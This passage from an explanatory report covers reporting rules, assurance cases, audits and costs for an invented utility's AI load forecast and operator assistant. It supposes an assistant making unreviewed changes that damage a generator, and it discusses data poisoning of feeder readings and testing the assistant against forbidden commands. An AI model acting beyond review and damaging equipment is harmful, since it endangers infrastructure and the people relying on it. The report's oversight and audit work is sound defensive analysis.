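The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a US law from 2022, will apply well beyond the grid. CISA sent its final rule to the White House on October 1, 2026, and it was still under review on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Companies will have 72 hours to report a substantial incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. An incident must jeopardise information or a system "without lawful authority", according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). A poisoned database fits that description if the effects are substantial, but model drift caused by customers buying air conditioners does not. Under the proposed rule, companies would have to keep records of a reported incident for two years, according to Infosecurity Magazine's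 *US* (2026), which cites an estimate of 316,000 covered organisations.

The EU's NIS2 directive requires organisations it covers to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The warning must indicate, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects a malicious act, so incidents without an attacker can also qualify as significant. But an AI system's bad forecast may not qualify until customers lose power.

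The AI Act defines a serious incident by the harm rather than the attacker, as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to outcomes such as a death, serious damage to property, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The provider of a high-risk system must report such a disruption within two days of becoming aware of it. The word "irreversible" could exclude most blackouts, because the power usually comes back. Providers with equivalent duties under other EU law are exempt from most of this reporting, and the invented operator might qualify for that exemption through NIS2.

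The table applies the four rules to invented failures, assuming that each rule covers the operator.

| Failure | CIP-008 | CIRCIA, as proposed | NIS2 | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift uses up the reserve, but emergency purchases prevent an outage | No | No | Probably not | No |
| Drift contributes to a six-hour blackout | No | No | Probably | Only if the harm is serious enough |
| Staff find falsified feeder readings before any harm | Possibly | If substantial | If they could have caused severe disruption | No |
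| The assistant makes a series of bad changes that nobody reviews, and damages a generator | No | No | Possibly | If the damage is serious |

A utility in the United States would have to report the blackout. NERC's EOP-004 standard requires a utility of this size to report any uncontrolled loss of at least 300 MW of customer demand that lasts at least 15 minutes, whatever the cause. But the report would describe an outage, and other utilities using the same model might never learn why it happened.

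No rule in the table clearly covers the first failure, although it is the most useful one to learn from because nobody has been hurt yet. The operator could fill this gap with an internal rule to open an incident file whenever the model exceeds its acceptance limit, demand exceeds the forecast plus the reserve, or the assistant reaches its 100 MW cap. It could also tell its vendor and neighbouring utilities. CISA accepts voluntary reports, but the questions MeriTalk describes in the agency's new form cover malware, hacking, social engineering and insiders, so they suit poisoning much better than drift.

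The incident file also helps show when a reporting deadline started. Suppose the CUSUM raises an alarm on Monday, the balance check fails on Wednesday, and on Thursday a technician finds that a correct meter reading has changed on its way to the database. Under CIRCIA, the 72-hour reporting period starts when the operator reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. The operator would say this happened on Thursday, while a regulator might say Wednesday. Without dated notes, the regulator might suspect that the operator already believed on Monday that there had been an incident.

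### An assurance case for the invented forecast

An assurance case brings together the test results, alarm records and incident files that the operator holds in several departments, and links them as evidence to a claim about the system. Kapusta and colleagues propose one for every AI-enabled system in the US Department of Defense. The top-level claim is that the system, when used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Developers break this claim into smaller ones, test and improve the system until the responsible people accept the case, and keep the case valid while the system is in use.

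The framework is meant to prevent failures that separate reviews can miss. For example, penetration testers might check a robot's software for familiar weaknesses and a safety board might approve its mechanical parts, without either examining whether a manipulated camera image could make the robot move dangerously. Each developer chooses the tests and decides which risks are acceptable. The method is plausible, but the framework describes its steps only at a high level and has no record of results.

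For the hypothetical operator, the top-level claim could be that, inside the operating domain, demand exceeds the forecast plus the reserve on no more than five days a year, and that the assistant cannot use up more than another 100 MW of the reserve. The case could look like this:

| Sub-claim | Evidence | When the evidence expires |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast errors are within the acceptance limit | Errors from the last 90 days, measured with independent meters | After one month, or at a CUSUM alarm |
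| The training data are sound | Balance check of feeder readings against generation and imports | At the next retraining |
| The current version was fit for release | Frozen test set, recent days and two-week parallel run | At the next retraining |
| Conditions are inside the operating domain | Temperature forecast and list of new large customers | At the end of each day |
| The assistant cannot exceed its limits | Forbidden commands sent to a test copy, all rejected | After one year, or when its permissions change |
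| Dispatchers catch most bad recommendations | Simulator session with 50 planted errors | After one year, or when the assistant's screen changes |
| The fallback works | One day of real scheduling with the fallback and its larger reserve | At the start of each summer |

Kapusta and colleagues call for reassessment at regular intervals, after major changes and when new risks appear, but do not give each piece of evidence its own expiry date. Separate dates suit this operator because some of its evidence goes out of date much sooner than the rest. If a data centre that needs 120 MW connects on July 10, the claim about the operating domain no longer holds from that day, although the simulator session remains valid until spring.

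A claim may still be true after its evidence expires, but nobody has recently shown that it is, so the operator should renew the evidence or rely on the system less. For example, the assistant could lose its permission to act alone if the simulator session is overdue, and the operator should postpone retraining if the balance check is overdue.

Because the model is retrained monthly, the 90 days of errors come from at least three versions. This error record shows that the operator's process has been producing good models, while the release tests cover the current version. A reviewer who saw only the first row might think the current model had a much longer record than it has.

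### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that someone whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will tend to explain away evidence that it isn't. The best-known example is the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. One caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, published in 2009, found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway and had missed the danger that destroyed it.

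Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who helped develop modern assurance cases, reply that a good case should contain the doubts as well as the support. Its writers list reasons why each claim might be false and then either answer them or leave them on record as open. For the invented forecast, the list might include:

- an attacker could control both the feeder meters and the independent meters
- a power station could fail on the same day as a large forecast error, leaving less than 600 MW in reserve
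- the 50 planted errors could be easier to spot than real ones

The reply is partly convincing, but people who believe in a system also choose which doubts to write down. Numerical limits help, because an average error of 300 MW breaks the limit whatever the team believes. Expiry dates help less, since a team can renew a weak test every year. The operator could ask someone outside the team to find the most likely way the case could be wrong. Leveson's criticism is strongest where nobody has that job, and it applies to any file of compliance evidence, even if the operator doesn't call it an assurance case.

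### Laboratory assumptions and operating conditions

Much of the research an operator might cite in such a case comes from experiments under easier conditions than the operator's own. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review from Australia's science agency CSIRO, examined 226 sources published mainly between 2015 and January 2026. It concludes that researchers typically assume repeatable offline tests, suitable data, clear system boundaries and attackers with limited powers. Operators have to keep equipment running, can test only in short windows, see only part of what is happening, and depend on vendors that do not let them inspect the model.

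Subasri and colleagues tested their drift monitor on old records, and Song and Wang studied poisoning by falsifying load values at random, so an operator should expect worse results than the published ones.

Thapa and colleagues propose five criteria for judging whether a safeguard would work in practice:

- the time from detection to containment
- explanations that help staff decide whether to trust, override or abandon a recommendation
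- resistance to attackers who combine several methods
- control over the supply chain, including a quick return to an earlier version
- incident response that treats models, data, prompts and permissions as things to isolate and preserve

Despite its name, the first criterion covers the time from the start of the unsafe behaviour until staff confirm that the danger is contained. Researchers usually report only how accurate or fast a detector is. For the invented forecast, the CUSUM takes about seven days to detect a bias of 300 MW, and there is a 38% chance that demand will exceed the forecast plus the reserve at least once in that time. If the alarm sounds on a Friday evening and nobody reads it until Monday, the period grows to about ten days and the chance rises to 50%. A rule that sends the alarm to the dispatcher on duty would remove most of the weekend delay at almost no cost.

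The operator can measure the second part of this delay in a drill by feeding false errors into a copy of the alarm system over a holiday weekend. Measuring the first part requires old logs, because staff can only tell when a drift began by looking back.

The review covers mainly language models and agents and includes safety failures only where they overlap with security, so it contains little about ordinary drift. Only 23 of its sources relate to how AI failures spread between systems. The researchers warn that their counts reflect what people have published, not how often incidents happen. They set no target values for the criteria, so an operator would have to choose its own maximum delay, just as it chose its acceptance limit.

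### Who could audit a model, and with what access

Ampyx Cyber's *FERC 2026 CIP Audit Findings* (2026), a consultant's summary, reports that in its audits for the year to September 2026, FERC found AI tools increasingly embedded in networks covered by the CIP standards. Operators generally had the tools under control but differed in how they handled the tools' access. FERC discussed the tools under CIP-004, which covers who may reach sensitive systems and information, not under any rule about the quality of their output.

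These auditors have much of the access they would need. FERC's staff request data, interview people at several levels, visit sites and watch equipment in operation, according to Industrial Defender's *FERC's 2025 Lessons Learned* (2025). Staff from NERC and its regional bodies took part in the 2026 audits. The auditors could check a forecast against its acceptance limit if a rule gave them that task. Until then, the operator could have its internal auditors, a consultancy or engineers from another utility do this. A certification body could check the management process under ISO/IEC 42001.

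One person will seldom have all the skills an audit needs. The audit needs someone who understands forecast errors and sampling, someone who can rerun a model, and someone who knows how a control room works. If the model connects to live equipment, the audit also needs an OT security specialist. Thapa and colleagues report that security teams often lack expertise in AI, so an operator should not assume that its existing auditor can do this work. The auditor also should not be someone who built the model or sells the tool under review.

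Auditors need read-only copies of the logs, saved model versions, data snapshots and independent meter readings, plus a test copy of the assistant. They don't need a connection to the live control network. For a purchased model, the contract has to give them access to the vendor's test records, because the vendor has little reason to grant it later.

With these materials, an audit of the invented forecast could take a few days. The auditors would recalculate the average error and standard deviation, follow one alarm from the first signal to the final decision, and send forbidden commands to the assistant's test copy. They would also rerun a random sample of past forecasts. If 5% of the entries were missing or impossible to reproduce, a sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

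### What it would cost a small utility

Suppose a utility with 10,000 customers relies on one purchased forecasting model. In the first year, its staff spend ten days setting limits and arranging the logs, six days on monthly checks and one day testing the fallback. At $600 a day, that costs $10,200. An outside reviewer spends five days at $2,000 a day, so the total is $20,200, or about $2 per customer. These rates are invented, and a real utility would use its own.

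A utility with a million customers might spend ten times as much on a larger set of models and still pay only 20 cents per customer. Small utilities can narrow this gap by sharing the work. If ten of them use the same product and three of the reviewer's five days concern the vendor, they can split the cost of those three days. Each then pays for 2.3 days instead of five, and its total falls to $14,800. In later years, without the set-up work, the total would be $8,800.

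If the model saves the utility less than that, forecasting from yesterday's peak and the change in temperature is cheaper. The utility would still need to compare the forecasts with actual demand, but an auditor could check the whole method in an afternoon.
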